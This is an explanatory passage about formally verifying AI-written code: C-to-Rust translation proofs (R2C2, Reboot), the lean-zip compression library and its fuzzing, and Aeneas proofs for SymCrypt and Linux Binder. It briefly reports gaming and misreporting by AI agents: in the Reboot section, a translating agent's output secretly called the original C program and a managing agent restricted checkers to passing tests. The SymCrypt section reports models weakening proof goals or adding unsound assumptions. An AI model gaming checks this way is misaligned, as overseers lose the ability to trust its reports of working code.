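Set inclusion can be chained. If Beh(A) ⊆ Beh(B) and Beh(B) ⊆ Beh(C), then Beh(A) ⊆ Beh(C). R2C2 gets from the Rust program to the C program in four links:

1. Replace the library calls in the Rust program with the bodies of the library functions.
2. Show that the result refines a C program prepared in the same way and annotated with the conditions that hold before and after each call.
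3. Turn the library bodies in the C program back into calls.
4. Remove the annotations.

Kim and colleagues proved links 1, 3 and 4 once for any pair of programs. Only link 2 depends on the translation, so an AI agent has to prove just that link each time.

The agent proves that the two programs behave the same by simulation, which means following them side by side and showing that their states continue to match. In `has_duplicate`, both programs copy the same list and sort their copies, which then represent the same sorted list. When the C loop is about to compare items i − 1 and i, the Rust loop is at the pair that starts at i − 1. They compare the same two numbers, so either both stop with the same answer or both move on to the next pair, where the same relation holds. The argument for one step applies to every step, so the proof covers lists of any length. The Rust program then frees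 its copy, and both programs return the same result.

Undefined behaviour in the C program shortens the proof. If the list is too long for the stack, the C program's behaviour is undefined as soon as it allocates the copy, and the agent has nothing more to prove for that input. The Rust program puts its copy on the heap, so it may still compute the answer.

R2C2 accepts the agent's proof under much the same rules as Trivet. The proof must have no gaps, add no axioms and leave the theorem unchanged. If the agent decides the theorem is false, it must supply an input on which the programs differ. R2C2 runs both programs on that input and rejects the input if the C program reaches undefined behaviour.

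### The empty list

The empty list shows which C program the proof is about. When n = 0, the C function declares a variable-length array of length zero. The C standard, as reproduced on the site Shape of Code, requires the length of such an array to "have a value greater than zero" each time the program evaluates it. According to the secure-coding rules of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), the behaviour is undefined if the length is not positive. Under the standard, a Rust translation could therefore do anything with an empty list.

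LLVM IR has its own rule for allocating zero bytes. LLVM (2018) kept the statement in its reference manual that a program may do this, but replaced the warning that the result is undefined with a warning that the returned pointer may not be unique. The developer efriedma (2018) proposed the new wording in *Clarify alloca of zero bytes* because it matched what LLVM already did. Under this rule, the compiled C program continues running, copies nothing, skips the loop and returns false.

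R2C2's input check for `has_duplicate` sets only an upper limit on the length, so it allows the empty list. The Rust program must also return false for that input, and it does. The proof therefore applies to the C program as Clang compiles it, which gives a definite result in a case that the C standard leaves open.

As long as Clang is correct, the compiled C program can only behave in ways that the C source allows. A proof about the compiled programs therefore also applies to the source. A counterexample may not, because the only differences between the two compiled programs may be in cases where the C source's behaviour is undefined.

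### Results on 519 programs

The 519 programs come from a benchmark that Yang, Takashima and colleagues (2024) assembled for *VERT*, an earlier tool for checking translations into Rust. Most solve programming exercises with loops, strings and tables, and 15 are parts of real projects. The programs average 13.3 lines, and the longest has 154. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Sol translated them into Rust, and a later version, GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote the proofs.

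R2C2 proved 486 translations correct and found counterexamples for 26. By checking these by hand, Kim and colleagues established that three of the translations were wrong:

- One C program stores the length of a string in a 32-bit integer. For a string of 2³² + 3 characters, the stored length is 3, and the program processes only three characters. The Rust version also cuts the length to 3 but then goes through the whole string, runs past the end of its array and stops with an error.
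- Two C programs request memory with a function that returns a null pointer if none is left. The Rust versions stop with an error instead.

Neither kind of error is likely in ordinary use. Kim and colleagues say that some users may want to accept the second kind, and that R2C2 could do so if its model of memory allocation never failed.

The other 30 translations remain unproved. For 23 of them, the counterexample was spurious because C does not define the source program's behavior on that input. Twenty involve signed overflow and three involve reading beyond a row of a table. In one overflow case, the C program makes a table with `sum + 1` columns, and the addition overflows if `sum` is the largest 32-bit integer. In the compiled C program, the result wraps around and is later converted to 2³¹ columns, while the Rust program converts the same result to a far larger number and stops with an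 error. The remaining seven translations use features that R2C2 does not support, such as records that contain pointers to records of the same type.

A false counterexample does not show that the translation is right on all other inputs. To get a proof, a user would have to exclude the undefined inputs, but R2C2 currently offers only a fixed set of restrictions, such as "positive" or "nonempty". Kim and colleagues expect arbitrary conditions to be easy to support.

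The benchmark also suits R2C2, because Kim and colleagues chose the common abstractions by looking at the benchmark programs and modelled only the library functions that those programs use. On new code, the success rate would depend on how many of its library functions somebody had already modelled.

Validation took 23.3 minutes and cost $2.91 on average, excluding the seven unsupported cases. The medians were 13.0 minutes and $1.09. The most expensive translation, which had three nested loops, took over five and a half hours and cost $44.31. On seven hard programs, GPT-6.1 Terra cost more than GPT-6.1 Sol ($40.77 per program against $27.29) despite its lower price per token, and it failed to finish one of them within six hours.

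Kim and colleagues also tried a larger program, the 312-line C reference implementation of the image-compression format QOI. R2C2 took 12.6 hours to validate the function that reads and decompresses an image file, and 7.0 hours to validate the one that compresses and writes it. Together, that is almost four minutes per line, about twice the average for the small programs.

QOI reads and writes files, so its traces contain more than an input and a result. R2C2 records an event each time a program opens, reads or closes a file, and the two programs' events must match. This is stricter than a user might want, because the proof fails if the C program reads a file in several pieces and the Rust program reads the same data all at once. The model also omits some details, such as how C buffers data before writing it.

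### Bounded and symbolic testing

Earlier tools searched for differences between the C program and its Rust translation without proving that there were none. One of them, VERT, compiles the C program to WebAssembly, a low-level format that web browsers can run, and then translates that into Rust by fixed rules. This Rust is almost unreadable, but it should behave like the original, so VERT uses it as a reference for judging the readable Rust from a language model. VERT first compares the two on random inputs. It then uses bounded model checking, which covers all inputs of a limited size but follows each loop only for a fixed number of iterations. With a limit of 14 iterations, it misses an error that first appears in the 15th.

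Yang and colleagues also included a stricter mode, which raises the loop limit until the checker can show that no loop exceeds it. Only 15 of their C programs passed this mode within the time limit with Claude 2, the best model they tried. Even then, it tests lists only up to the length used in a sample call.

Bai and Palit (2025), in *RustAssure*, used symbolic execution, which runs a function on symbols instead of numbers and gives a formula for the result. Their tool represents the C and Rust formulas as graphs and counts the changes needed to turn one into the other. If no changes are needed, the formulas match. The tool can find errors that ordinary tests miss. In a text-processing library, the C function returns the first byte of an invalid character, but a model's translation returned a half-decoded value, which the library's own tests did not check.

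RustAssure uses symbolic execution, which can in principle explore every path through a program, but it fixes each list at 100 elements and stops after three hours per function. In Bai and Palit's own experiments, it reached between 72% and 96% of the Rust instructions, depending on the program and the model.

Kim and colleagues ran both tools on their 519 translations:

| Result | R2C2 | VERT | RustAssure |
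|---|---|---|---|
| Proved, or no difference found | 486 | 158 | 147 |
| Counterexample or difference reported | 26 | 132 | 74 |
| No result | 7 | 229 | 298 |

In the first row, R2C2's 486 results are proofs for all permitted inputs, while the other tools' results mean only that they found no difference within their limits. VERT also reported counterexamples for 120 translations that R2C2 proved correct, but none was genuine. In 65 cases, VERT had called the function with invalid inputs, such as an array together with the wrong length. In 32, it had required equal results where refinement allows a difference, and in 23, its preprocessing had changed the program. Neither tool produced a valid counterexample for any of the three wrong translations.

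### Six interpreters translated without proofs

R2C2's programs are far smaller than those in Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026), *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*. Their system, Reboot, translated six interpreters (programs that run other programs), each with 6,000 to 23,000 lines of C. One of them, mujs, runs JavaScript. Reboot used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and each translation took 28 to 90 hours and cost about $460 to $1,780. People intervened 1 to 11 times per interpreter, for roughly five minutes each time.

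Reboot checks its work with tests. It first removes features one by one from the interpreter written in C. The stripped-down mujs, for example, can do little more than print text. Reboot translates this minimal version into Rust and then restores the features a few at a time, testing the whole program at each stage. One AI agent runs the tests and looks for cheating, such as hard-coded answers, and another reviews the code.

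All six translations passed every test that Reboot had been given. Wang and colleagues then ran tests that it had not been given, and the pass rates fell to between 62% and 92%. The original C version of mujs passes 9,853 tests in the official JavaScript test suite, and the Rust version passes 8,268 of those. On the other 1,585, the translation behaves differently from the C program.

Wang and colleagues also put 20 known security flaws back into mujs and translated it again. A review of the Rust code found that 14 were gone and four now caused other failures, such as crashes, instead of memory corruption. The remaining two exhaust the stack, which Rust does not prevent. The translation removed the memory corruption, but the Rust version still gave wrong answers on many programs.

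Tests are also easier to evade than a fixed theorem. When Reboot tried to translate the largest interpreter all at once instead of feature by feature, the translating agent wrote a program that called the original C version. Another agent caught this. In a second attempt, the managing agent told the checking agents to look only at tests that already passed.

R2C2 could not yet do Reboot's checking. It does not support records that point to other records of the same type, which interpreters usually use to store programs as trees. Even if it did, the 17,090 lines of mujs would take about 1,070 hours at the QOI rate of almost four minutes per line.

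### What remains trusted

Anyone who relies on an R2C2 proof has to trust the following:

- Clang's front end and early optimisations, which turn the C source into LLVM IR. If Clang misread the source, the proof would be about a different program.
- rustc's front end, for conclusions about the Rust source.
- The compilers' back ends, which turn LLVM IR into machine code. The Rust back end matters to anyone who runs the translation, and the C back end to anyone who expects it to match the old compiled program.
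- The semantics of LLVM IR, including its model of memory, and the parser that reads LLVM IR into Rocq.
- The library specifications, which cover 29 built-in LLVM operations, 25 C functions and 49 Rust functions. Kim and colleagues proved the C specifications against their own models of the functions, but they assume the Rust ones.
- The drivers, and the definitions of behaviour and refinement.
- Rocq's kernel, and eight axioms from the Rocq libraries that R2C2 uses.
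- The operating system and hardware.

An AI agent helps to determine the drivers by deciding which C argument corresponds to which Rust argument, and its decision becomes part of the theorem. Kim and colleagues write that the agents need not be trusted, which is true of the agent that writes the proof but not of this one. Suppose a C function computes a − b and a faulty translation computes b − a. The translation could pass if the agent paired the arguments the wrong way round. A person therefore has to check the pairing, which takes only moments.

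R2C2 also edits the compiled programs before the proof begins. Its semantics leaves out undef, another special value in LLVM IR, which stands for an arbitrary value. R2C2 replaces undef with poison in the compiled C and with zero or null in the compiled Rust. Both changes make refinement easier to prove. Kim and colleagues argue that the changes are harmless in most cases if the translation uses only safe Rust, and they confirmed by hand that their results were not affected.

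Whether a proved translation behaves like the C program also depends on the compiler settings. In the Rust programs that R2C2 compares, integer addition wraps around on overflow, but Wang and colleagues note that Rust's debug builds stop with an error. A debug build of a proved translation could therefore stop where the C program would continue.

### Checking the compiler's optimisations

LLVM appears several times on this list, and a significant share of its reported bugs are faults in its optimisations. Liao and colleagues built Trivet, the September 2026 tool described earlier, to check such optimisations one rewrite at a time.

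Before a language model writes Trivet's Lean proofs, an ordinary program divides each proof into cases according to where undefined behaviour or poison could arise. The program settles the routine cases and leaves gaps in the outline for the model to fill. Liao and colleagues tested how much the outline helps on 60 valid rewrites without loops. The model proved all 60 with the outline and 47 without it. For those 47, the outline cut the average cost from $13.23 to $1.47.

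LLVM's developers use an automatic checker called Alive2, which is much faster than Trivet on simple cases. But Alive2 works only for fixed sizes of integer and follows loops for a limited number of iterations. Trivet can prove a rewrite for integers of every size and for any number of iterations. It also handles some arithmetic that Alive2 can't. For example, dividing x by y, rounding down and multiplying by y never gives more than x. For 32-bit integers, Alive2 could not confirm this in two hours, while Trivet proved it in under six minutes.

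Trivet failed to settle only one rewrite, which replaces a loop that adds x to a total n times with the single multiplication x × n. The rewrite fails when x is poison and n is 0, an edge case like the empty list in `has_duplicate`. The loop never uses x and returns 0, while the multiplication returns poison. This makes the new version less defined than the old one, so the rewrite is invalid. The model used up its five attempts without finding this case.

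Trivet does not remove the compilers from R2C2's trusted base. It handles only integer calculations, without memory or floating-point numbers, so it cannot handle the arrays in `has_duplicate`. The only loops it supports are simple ones that the rewrite eliminates. It checks individual rewrites but does not verify the LLVM code that applies them. Its proofs use a Lean definition of LLVM IR, while R2C2 uses a Rocq one, so combining the two would require showing that the definitions agree.

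## A compression library rewritten in Lean, and the bugs found outside its proofs

lean-zip is a compression library in Lean that AI agents wrote, and in large part proved correct, in early 2026. Kim Morrison led the project at the Lean Focused Research Organization, the nonprofit that develops Lean. The library reads and writes the same formats as zlib, a C library that countless programs use to compress data. Its main theorem states that decompressing compressed data returns the original. R2C2's theorem compares a Rust program with its C source, but this one does not involve zlib's C code at all.

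### Translation or new implementation

lean-zip is better described as a new implementation of zlib's compression format than as a translation of its C code, although De Moura writes in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that an AI agent "converted" zlib to Lean. In the first step he describes, Claude, a general-purpose model with no special training in proofs, wrote a readable Lean implementation of the format. Claude had probably seen zlib's source in training, but the format has a public standard that a programmer can follow without looking at the C code.

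Nobody has proved that lean-zip behaves like the C library, so anyone who replaces one with the other is relying on tests. De Moura writes that the Lean version passed the library's existing test suite, "confirming behavioral equivalence". That claim is too strong, because Reboot's interpreters also passed all their original tests and then failed many new ones.

The two libraries can also produce different output when both are right, because the same data usually has many valid compressed forms. A program that compares compressed files byte by byte might therefore treat a correct lean-zip file as wrong. On the other hand, a new implementation does not have to reproduce the old one's bugs.

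The project began on 19 February, according to *Why Lean?* (2026), a set of case studies on verified software, and de Moura published the main theorem on 28 February. By late April, about 660 AI sessions had produced 653 accepted changes and 20,606 lines of specifications and proofs. The decompressor took four sessions to write and 25 to prove correct. The compressor and the proofs that connect the two took about 80 more sessions. De Moura reports "minimal human guidance", but according to *Why Lean?* a human expert decided what to prove and worked out why the harder proofs failed.

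### The round-trip theorem

zlib's format is built on DEFLATE, which IETF's *DEFLATE Compressed Data Format Specification version 1.3* (1996) describes as a combination of two methods, LZ77 and Huffman coding. LZ77 replaces repeated text with a pointer to the earlier copy. In "banana banana", the second word becomes "go back 7 characters and copy 6". Huffman coding then gives common symbols short strings of bits and rare ones longer strings. The zlib format adds a short header and a checksum, a number computed from the data that helps to detect damage.

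In slightly simplified notation, the theorem of February 2026 is:

```
for all data and level:
  size(data) < 2³⁰  →  decompress(compress(data, level)) = ok(data)
```

The limit of 2³⁰ bytes is one gibibyte, and `ok` means the decompressor finished without an error. The level controls how much computation the compressor uses to shrink the data. lean-zip's levels run from 0 to 9, but the theorem covers all 256 values that fit in a byte.

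The size limit has two explanations. De Moura calls it an artefact of the proof. Lean must be able to verify that a recursive function always finishes, and one way to ensure this is to give it a counter, called fuel, that goes down at every step. The limit guaranteed that the fuel would not run out, and de Moura thought a human engineer would have removed it. *Why Lean?* instead describes the limit as a guard against zip bombs, small files that become enormous when decompressed.

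A later version of the theorem, in Lean's slides for a June talk (2026), fits the second explanation better. The caller now chooses a maximum output size, which replaces the fixed gibibyte, and the theorem holds for data up to that size. Some such limit is unavoidable, because a decompressor with a maximum has to reject anything larger. Slides for a March talk, de Moura's *Lean* (2026), nevertheless present the code as proved correct "For every possible input".

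### A compressor that compresses nothing

The theorem does not require the compressor to make anything smaller. These two functions satisfy it:

```lean
def compress (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8) : ByteArray := data
def decompress (z : ByteArray) : Except String ByteArray := .ok z
```

A compressor and a decompressor that both return their input unchanged always preserve the data, but they save no space and cannot read ordinary zlib files. Like the theorem about `average`, the round-trip theorem is true but too weak to single out the intended program.

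The theorem can also hold despite subtler errors. Suppose the compressor and the decompressor both misread the standard and count distances from the wrong starting point. Each would undo the other's mistake, but lean-zip could not exchange files with other programs.

The theorem also covers only compressed data that lean-zip produced. The decompressor could reject a valid file from another program, or return the wrong contents for it, without contradicting the theorem. This matters for security because people often decompress files from strangers.

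### Connecting the code to the DEFLATE standard

The DEFLATE standard mostly defines decompression. Nayuki's *Unspecified edge cases in the DEFLATE standard* explains that any compressed data that decompresses to the right result complies with it. So if lean-zip's decompressor follows the standard, the round-trip theorem shows that its compressor does too, for all data within the size limit. Whether the decompressor follows the standard has to be established separately.

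*Why Lean?* also lists round-trip theorems for raw DEFLATE data and for gzip, a related file format, as well as results about the individual parts.

The decompressor reads bits from an array of bytes and keeps track of its position, much as a C program would, while the project's specification treats the input as a plain list of bits. One theorem shows that the code and the specification are at the same bit after every step. This rules out off-by-one errors, which are common in such code and hard to find by testing.

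Another theorem shows that no Huffman code is the beginning of a longer one. Without this property, the decompressor could not tell where a code ends. DEFLATE files list only the length of each code, and the decompressor works out the codes from the lengths. For lengths 1, 2, 3 and 3, the codes are 0, 10, 110 and 111. For lengths 1, 1 and 2, no suitable codes exist, because 0 and 1 are both taken and every two-bit code starts with one of them. In general, lengths l₁, l₂, … are possible only if

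```
2^(−l₁) + 2^(−l₂) + … ≤ 1
```

The first set adds up to exactly 1 and the second to 1.25. A related theorem in lean-zip shows that the procedure for assigning codes never runs out of codes at any length.

The checksum theorems show that the checksum of two joined pieces of data can be computed from the checksum of the first piece and the contents of the second. The gzip proof uses this and about 15 other results instead of reasoning about the whole file again.

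These theorems connect the code to a description of DEFLATE written in Lean. No theorem can connect that description to the standard, which is written in English. Nayuki lists cases that the standard leaves open. Only review, or a test with files from other software, could reveal a misreading that affected both the description and the code. zlib's test suite is therefore part of the evidence that lean-zip reads ordinary files correctly.

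### The fuzzing experiment

In April 2026 a blogger attacked lean-zip with automated tools, including fuzzing, which runs a program on very many generated inputs to find crashes. The blogger published the results as *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. Before the attack, the blogger removed the theorems, specifications and documentation to keep the Claude agent running it from seeing that the code was verified and stopping early. The blogger also removed lean-zip's connections to the original C library, leaving only the Lean code to attack.

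The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours against six parts of the library, including its decompressors, compressor and code for extracting ZIP and tar archives. Other tools checked for memory errors that might not cause a crash. The agent also wrote 48 malicious files by hand, modelled on known security flaws in zlib. In 105,823,818 runs, the fuzzers found four inputs that crashed the program. The experiment found no memory errors in lean-zip's Lean code, but it exposed two bugs that the proofs did not cover: a denial of service in lean-zip's own archive parser and a memory error in Lean's runtime.

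The absence of memory errors is due more to Lean than to the round-trip theorem, which does not cover memory. Ordinary Lean code cannot write outside an array, even if nobody has proved anything about it. The agent also credited Lean's type system. The experiment is not strong evidence that lean-zip decompresses correctly either, because crash and memory checks do not detect wrong output.

#### The archive parser

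A ZIP archive contains a directory that gives the compressed size of each file. lean-zip's parser passed this size to the function that reads the file without comparing it with the size of the archive. The directory of a 156-byte archive could list a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), and lean-zip would try to reserve that much memory and crash. The standard `unzip` program checks the size first.

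The blogger had described the stripped-down library as "purely the verified code", but nobody had proved any theorems about its parser. Trying to prove that the parser never requests more bytes than the archive contains would have exposed the mistake, because the proof would have been impossible.

#### The runtime

The memory error was in the C++ code that Lean's runtime uses to reserve memory. To store an array of n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24, because each array has a 24-byte header. On a 64-bit computer this sum wraps around at 2⁶⁴, like the overflow in the `average` example. For the largest possible n, 2⁶⁴ − 1, the result is 23. The runtime reserved 23 bytes, then let the program read a file into them as if there were room for 2⁶⁴ − 1. Anything that did not fit overwrote neighbouring memory. Attackers sometimes use such errors, called heap overflows, to take control of a program.

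An unchecked size field in a ZIP archive could trigger both bugs. A very large size made the program run out of memory, and a size close to 2⁶⁴ made the runtime reserve far too little memory. A check in the parser would have prevented both in lean-zip, but other Lean programs could still have triggered the runtime bug, which affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point.

Lean's developers fixed it quickly. According to Lean's notes for version 4.29.1 (2026), released on 14 April, the runtime now checks the arithmetic wherever it reserves memory in this way, and a request that is too large causes an out-of-memory error. Lean's notes for version 4.28.1 (2026) record the same fix, released the same day for the older 4.28 series. The fix does not repair the parser, so an archive with an absurd size would still stop a program that did not check the size.

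### The dispute over the title

The title of the post annoyed some readers, who took it to mean that Lean had accepted a false proof. They pointed out that no proved statement had failed, since one bug was in code without theorems and the other was in the runtime, not in the kernel that checks proofs. The theorems would still hold once both bugs were fixed. The blogger replied that someone who loses their bitcoins to a buffer overflow will not be consoled that it was in the runtime, because users run the whole program.

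The critics are right about the proofs, because the theorem describes Lean functions as mathematical objects, which never run out of memory or call C++ code. In Lorica's interview *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (2026), de Moura says that trusting a result proved in Lean requires trusting only the kernel. The blogger goes too far in stating that every Lean proof assumes a correct runtime. A faulty runtime could in principle affect a proof checker that runs on it, but that is a different problem from a faulty proof, and other checkers can repeat the check.

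The blogger is right about the program. A theorem about `compress` applies to the compiled program only if the compiler and the runtime are correct. Only the post's title is misleading, since the blogger quotes the theorem in full and states that both bugs were outside the proofs. Some of the publicity for lean-zip was also broader than its theorems. A reader who heard that AI had converted zlib to Lean and proved the code correct could reasonably have expected the proofs to cover the archive parser.

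Some critics also doubted that anyone runs compiled Lean code in production. The blogger cited SampCert, a library for protecting personal data in statistics, which Amazon uses in one of its cloud services. But according to Lean's June slides, the deployed version of SampCert does not pass through Lean's compiler. A separate tool extracts the code, so that tool must be trusted instead of the compiler.

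The blogger compares this pattern of bugs with the results of earlier fuzzing of CompCert, which found bugs in the compiler's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisations.

### What remains trusted

To rely on the round-trip theorem, people have to trust Lean's kernel, the axioms, and the definitions that the theorem uses. To rely on a running copy of lean-zip, they also have to trust the following:

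- The project's Lean description of DEFLATE, and the tests that connect it to the standard and to other software.
- Lean's compiler, and the C compiler that turns its output into machine code.
- The runtime, including the parts that reserve memory and read files.
- The code without theorems, which in April included the ZIP archive parser.
- The operating system and hardware.

Users also have to check which functions their program calls. The project's README, *lean-zip*, describes the package as "bindings" for zlib and Zstandard, which means that Lean programs can use it to call those C libraries. Its first example uses `Zlib.compress`, but the theorem is about `ZlibEncode.compress`. A program that calls the C library gets no guarantee from the Lean proof.

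The README also lists two known weaknesses. While lean-zip extracts an archive, an attacker with access to the same computer could replace a folder with a link, so that files are written somewhere else. When a program decompresses data piece by piece, lean-zip sets no limit on the total output, so the program has to guard against zip bombs itself.

### Making the code faster

Pnueli and colleagues worried that having to redo proofs would discourage developers from improving verified software. In lean-zip, AI agents redo the proofs. By February, the project was already applying de Moura's idea of proving that a fast program is equivalent to a simple one.

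Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, describes how agents repeatedly changed lean-zip's code to make it faster, with Lean checking the proof after each change. If a change broke the proof, the agents had to repair the code or the proof before the project could accept the change. This let them try risky optimisations without a person inspecting each one. In a published benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 MB of test files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a library written in Rust. Other highly optimised libraries were still faster, and lean-zip used more memory.

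This way of working requires proofs that are easy to repair. Many early proofs used `simp`, a general-purpose simplification tactic, in a form that can stop working when Lean's libraries change. *Why Lean?* reports that the project removed all of these uses, roughly 129, in 30 sets of changes.

The round-trip theorem would not rule out every bad optimisation. DEFLATE allows a compressor to store data uncompressed, which is useful for files that cannot be made smaller. An agent told only to increase speed could make the compressor store everything this way at every compression level. The output would comply with the standard and the theorem would still hold, but the files would be slightly larger than the originals. The benchmark has to measure output size as well as time to catch this.

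## Production Rust code carried into Lean by a rule-based translator

Most companies couldn't replace their working software with a new Lean program like lean-zip, but they can keep a program in Rust and prove theorems about a Lean translation of it. A tool called Aeneas translates the code by fixed rules, AI models write the proofs, and Lean's kernel checks them. Microsoft uses this method for its cryptographic library SymCrypt, and the company Runtime Verification has applied it to parts of Linux.

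In lf-lean and R2C2, an AI model translated the program and a proof showed that the translation was correct. With Aeneas, no proof connects the Lean copy to the Rust program, so anyone who relies on the theorems has to trust that Aeneas translated the program correctly.

### From Rust to pure functions

A program called Charon first translates the Rust compiler's intermediate representation, MIR, into LLBC, a small language that explicitly shows when one part of a program borrows a value from another. Aeneas then translates LLBC into pure Lean functions, which compute a result from their inputs and change nothing in memory.

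Rust programs do change memory, often through mutable references. A function that receives a `&mut u64` may change a 64-bit number that belongs to its caller. Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, give an example that replaces a number with its remainder after division by 3,329. In slightly adapted form, it is:

```rust
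const Q: u64 = 3329;
const R: u64 = 1_290_168;      // 2^32 / Q, rounded up

fn reduce(x: &mut u64) {
    let q = (*x * R) >> 32;    // multiply by R, divide by 2^32
    *x -= q * Q;
}
```

If the caller's number is 5,000, q is 1 and the function changes the number to 1,671. Aeneas produces a Lean function like this:

```lean
def reduce (x : U64) : Result U64 := do
  let p ← x * R
  let q ← p >>> 32#i32
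  let m ← q * Q
  x - m
```

The Lean version returns the new number instead of overwriting the old one. The type `Result` also covers runs that produce no number. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) lists its three cases: a normal result, a panic (Rust's term for stopping with an error) and a run that never ends. If any step of `reduce` overflows, the whole function fails.

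Ho and colleagues prove that for every x below 2Q, `reduce` succeeds and returns the right remainder. The limit on x is necessary because for x = 2,173,836, the rounding in R makes q one too large, and the subtraction would go below zero. Nothing overflows within the limit, so the theorem holds whether or not the program is compiled to stop on overflow.

### Why the borrow rules matter

Aeneas can replace a change in memory with a returned value because Rust restricts references. While a mutable reference to a value is in use, the program cannot reach that value in any other way. C has no such rule:

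```c
int f(int *x, int *y) { *x = 1; *y = 2; return *x; }
```

This function returns 1 if x and y point to different numbers, but 2 if they point to the same one. A pure function that received only the two numbers could not distinguish these cases, so a proof about the C version needs a model of memory and addresses. In safe Rust, the compiler rejects any call in which both arguments point to the same number, so the function always returns 1. *Aeneas* (Ho and Protzenko, 2022) uses this property to define the meaning of such programs without a model of memory.

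When a Rust function returns a mutable reference, its Lean translation needs a backward function. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) describes how this works for `index_mut`, which returns a mutable reference to one element of a vector. The Lean version returns the element together with a backward function that builds the updated vector. If the vector is [3, 1, 3] and the caller changes the middle element to 7, the backward function takes the 7 and returns [3, 7, 3].

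Aeneas cannot translate most code that escapes Rust's borrow rules. It has limited support for `unsafe` Rust, in which programmers may do things that the compiler cannot check. It does not support raw pointers, concurrency or interior mutability, which lets a program change a value through a shared reference. AeneasVerif, the project that maintains the tool, is working on support for unsafe and concurrent code. For now, people have to write models by hand for functions that use these features.

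Floating-point arithmetic is missing too, according to *AutoSpec* (2026), which extends Aeneas for mathematical programs. One of its extensions replaces some of Rust's number types with mathematical ones. This makes proofs easier, but the theorems no longer cover the limits of machine arithmetic, as in the `average` example.

Another tool, hax, translates Rust into several proof languages. Klaus and colleagues cite an analysis that found hax's output differed in meaning from the original Rust for certain patterns, so fixed rules do not guarantee a correct translation. Cryspen's README for the project, *Hax*, now recommends a route to Lean that uses Charon and Aeneas.

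### SymCrypt

SymCrypt is the main cryptographic library of Windows and Azure Linux. Most of it is still in C and assembly, but Microsoft is gradually moving it to Rust. The first released proofs cover the Rust versions of SHA-3, which computes short fingerprints of data, and ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key and should withstand attacks by quantum computers. Preview builds of Windows already use this code, according to Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*. Ho and colleagues also verified several algorithms that SymCrypt does not yet distribute in Rust, such as the signature method ML-DSA.

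The theorems relate the Rust code to the published standard for each algorithm, not to the old C code. Ho and colleagues transcribed the standards into Lean, line by line where possible, so that reviewers can read the two side by side. The Lean specifications are executable, so the team also ran them on official test data. The team also proved claims that the standards state without proof, such as the upper limit on how often ML-KEM decryption fails.

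| Lines | Standard | Lean specification | Rust code | Lean proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-3 | 1,847 | 140 | 1,741 | 10,823 |
| ML-KEM | 3,628 | 308 | 2,349 | 25,389 |
| All verified components | 25,729 | 2,827 | 16,680 | 124,777 |

People have to review the specifications and the theorems about SymCrypt's public functions. They don't have to review the proofs, which are by far the longest part, because Lean's kernel checks them.

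AI agents wrote nearly all of these proofs, for about 5,100 theorems. They also helped draft specifications. The work on each algorithm had four stages: formalising the standard, surveying the code, stating a theorem for every Rust function, and proving the theorems. During the last stage, the agents needed human approval to edit the specifications, the axioms or the Rust code. Ho and colleagues report that models still try to cheat by weakening a goal or adding an unsound assumption.

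The team estimates the cost at a few dollars per line of Rust. One central part of ML-KEM originally took them about six months, while an agent now takes about a week to formalise, implement and verify a whole algorithm, plus a few days of human review. The team does not present this speedup as a measurement of AI's contribution, since the other tools also improved.

One proof shows that a loop in ML-KEM always ends. The loop draws 12-bit numbers, discarding any that are 3,329 or larger, until it has filled an array, so there is no obvious limit on how long it could run. An agent wrote the 1,400-line proof in less than an hour, based on an argument that two cryptographers had published.

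For ML-DSA, an agent also wrote the Rust program. It followed the standard for correctness and SymCrypt's C version for the interface and low-level choices. This is close to an AI translation from C to Rust, but the proof shows that the Rust program meets the standard, not that it matches the C program. Users therefore don't have to trust the agent that wrote the Rust, only the tools that translated it into Lean.

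### Bugs that the proofs exposed

One bug was in the Rust port of SHA-3. A function called `extract` writes its output in three phases: single bytes until it reaches the end of an 8-byte block, then whole blocks, then any remaining bytes. After the first phase, the port wrote the whole blocks at the start of the output, over the bytes it had just written. The error appeared only if a call began partway through a block. When an agent could not complete the proof for that case, it drafted a bug report and suggested a one-line fix. SymCrypt's developers found the same bug independently through testing that compared the outputs of different implementations.

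A second bug was in FrodoKEM, an experimental alternative to ML-KEM. A function that compares two arrays shifted a number by 8 bits instead of 16, so it would return "equal" for the arrays [0] and [65535]. Ho and colleagues call the bug dangerous because it could make the program's output depend on a secret it should not reveal. After the correction, their automatic tactics proved the function correct.

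### Binder, and a part modelled by hand

This account of Runtime Verification's Linux work relies on posts by the company, which sells verification services. The first target was Binder, the part of Android through which apps communicate with system services. Klaus (2026) explains in *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* that Binder's driver, recently rewritten in Rust, constantly reads data that a malicious app could control. The driver's maintainer wanted to know that no input could make it panic, because a panic in the kernel can stop the whole device.

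The company proved that for every input, the driver's deserialiser (the part that turns incoming bytes into objects) returns either a valid object or an error code. The theorem does not cover the rest of the driver, and it depends on an axiom about `size_of`, the Rust function that gives the size of a type.

Charon could process the deserialiser, but Aeneas produced no Lean for its core because it does not support unions, which are blocks of memory that a program can read as several different types. The company replaced the union with an array of 40 bytes and wrote functions that read each field from a fixed position. Compile-time checks compare these positions and sizes with those in the kernel's data structures.

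Klaus acknowledges that the proof is about the re-modelled code. The checks would catch a field in the wrong place, but they don't prove that the new code behaves like the old. Both Aeneas and the manual translation from Rust to simpler Rust must therefore be trusted. The company used the same workaround in its earlier cryptography work. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* calls such models "semantically equivalent" to the production code, but offers no proof.

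*Refactoring and Equivalence in Rust* (2026) describes how to use Charon and Aeneas to prove that two versions of a Rust function are equivalent. This method would not work for Binder because Aeneas cannot translate its original code.

Klaus also reports that the company ran all 92,000 lines of the kernel's Rust through the "extraction stage" with no failures caused by a language feature. This stage seems to be Charon's step. Binder passed that step too, so the result is little evidence of how much of the kernel Aeneas could translate.

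### Rewriting C in Rust, then fuzzing and proving it

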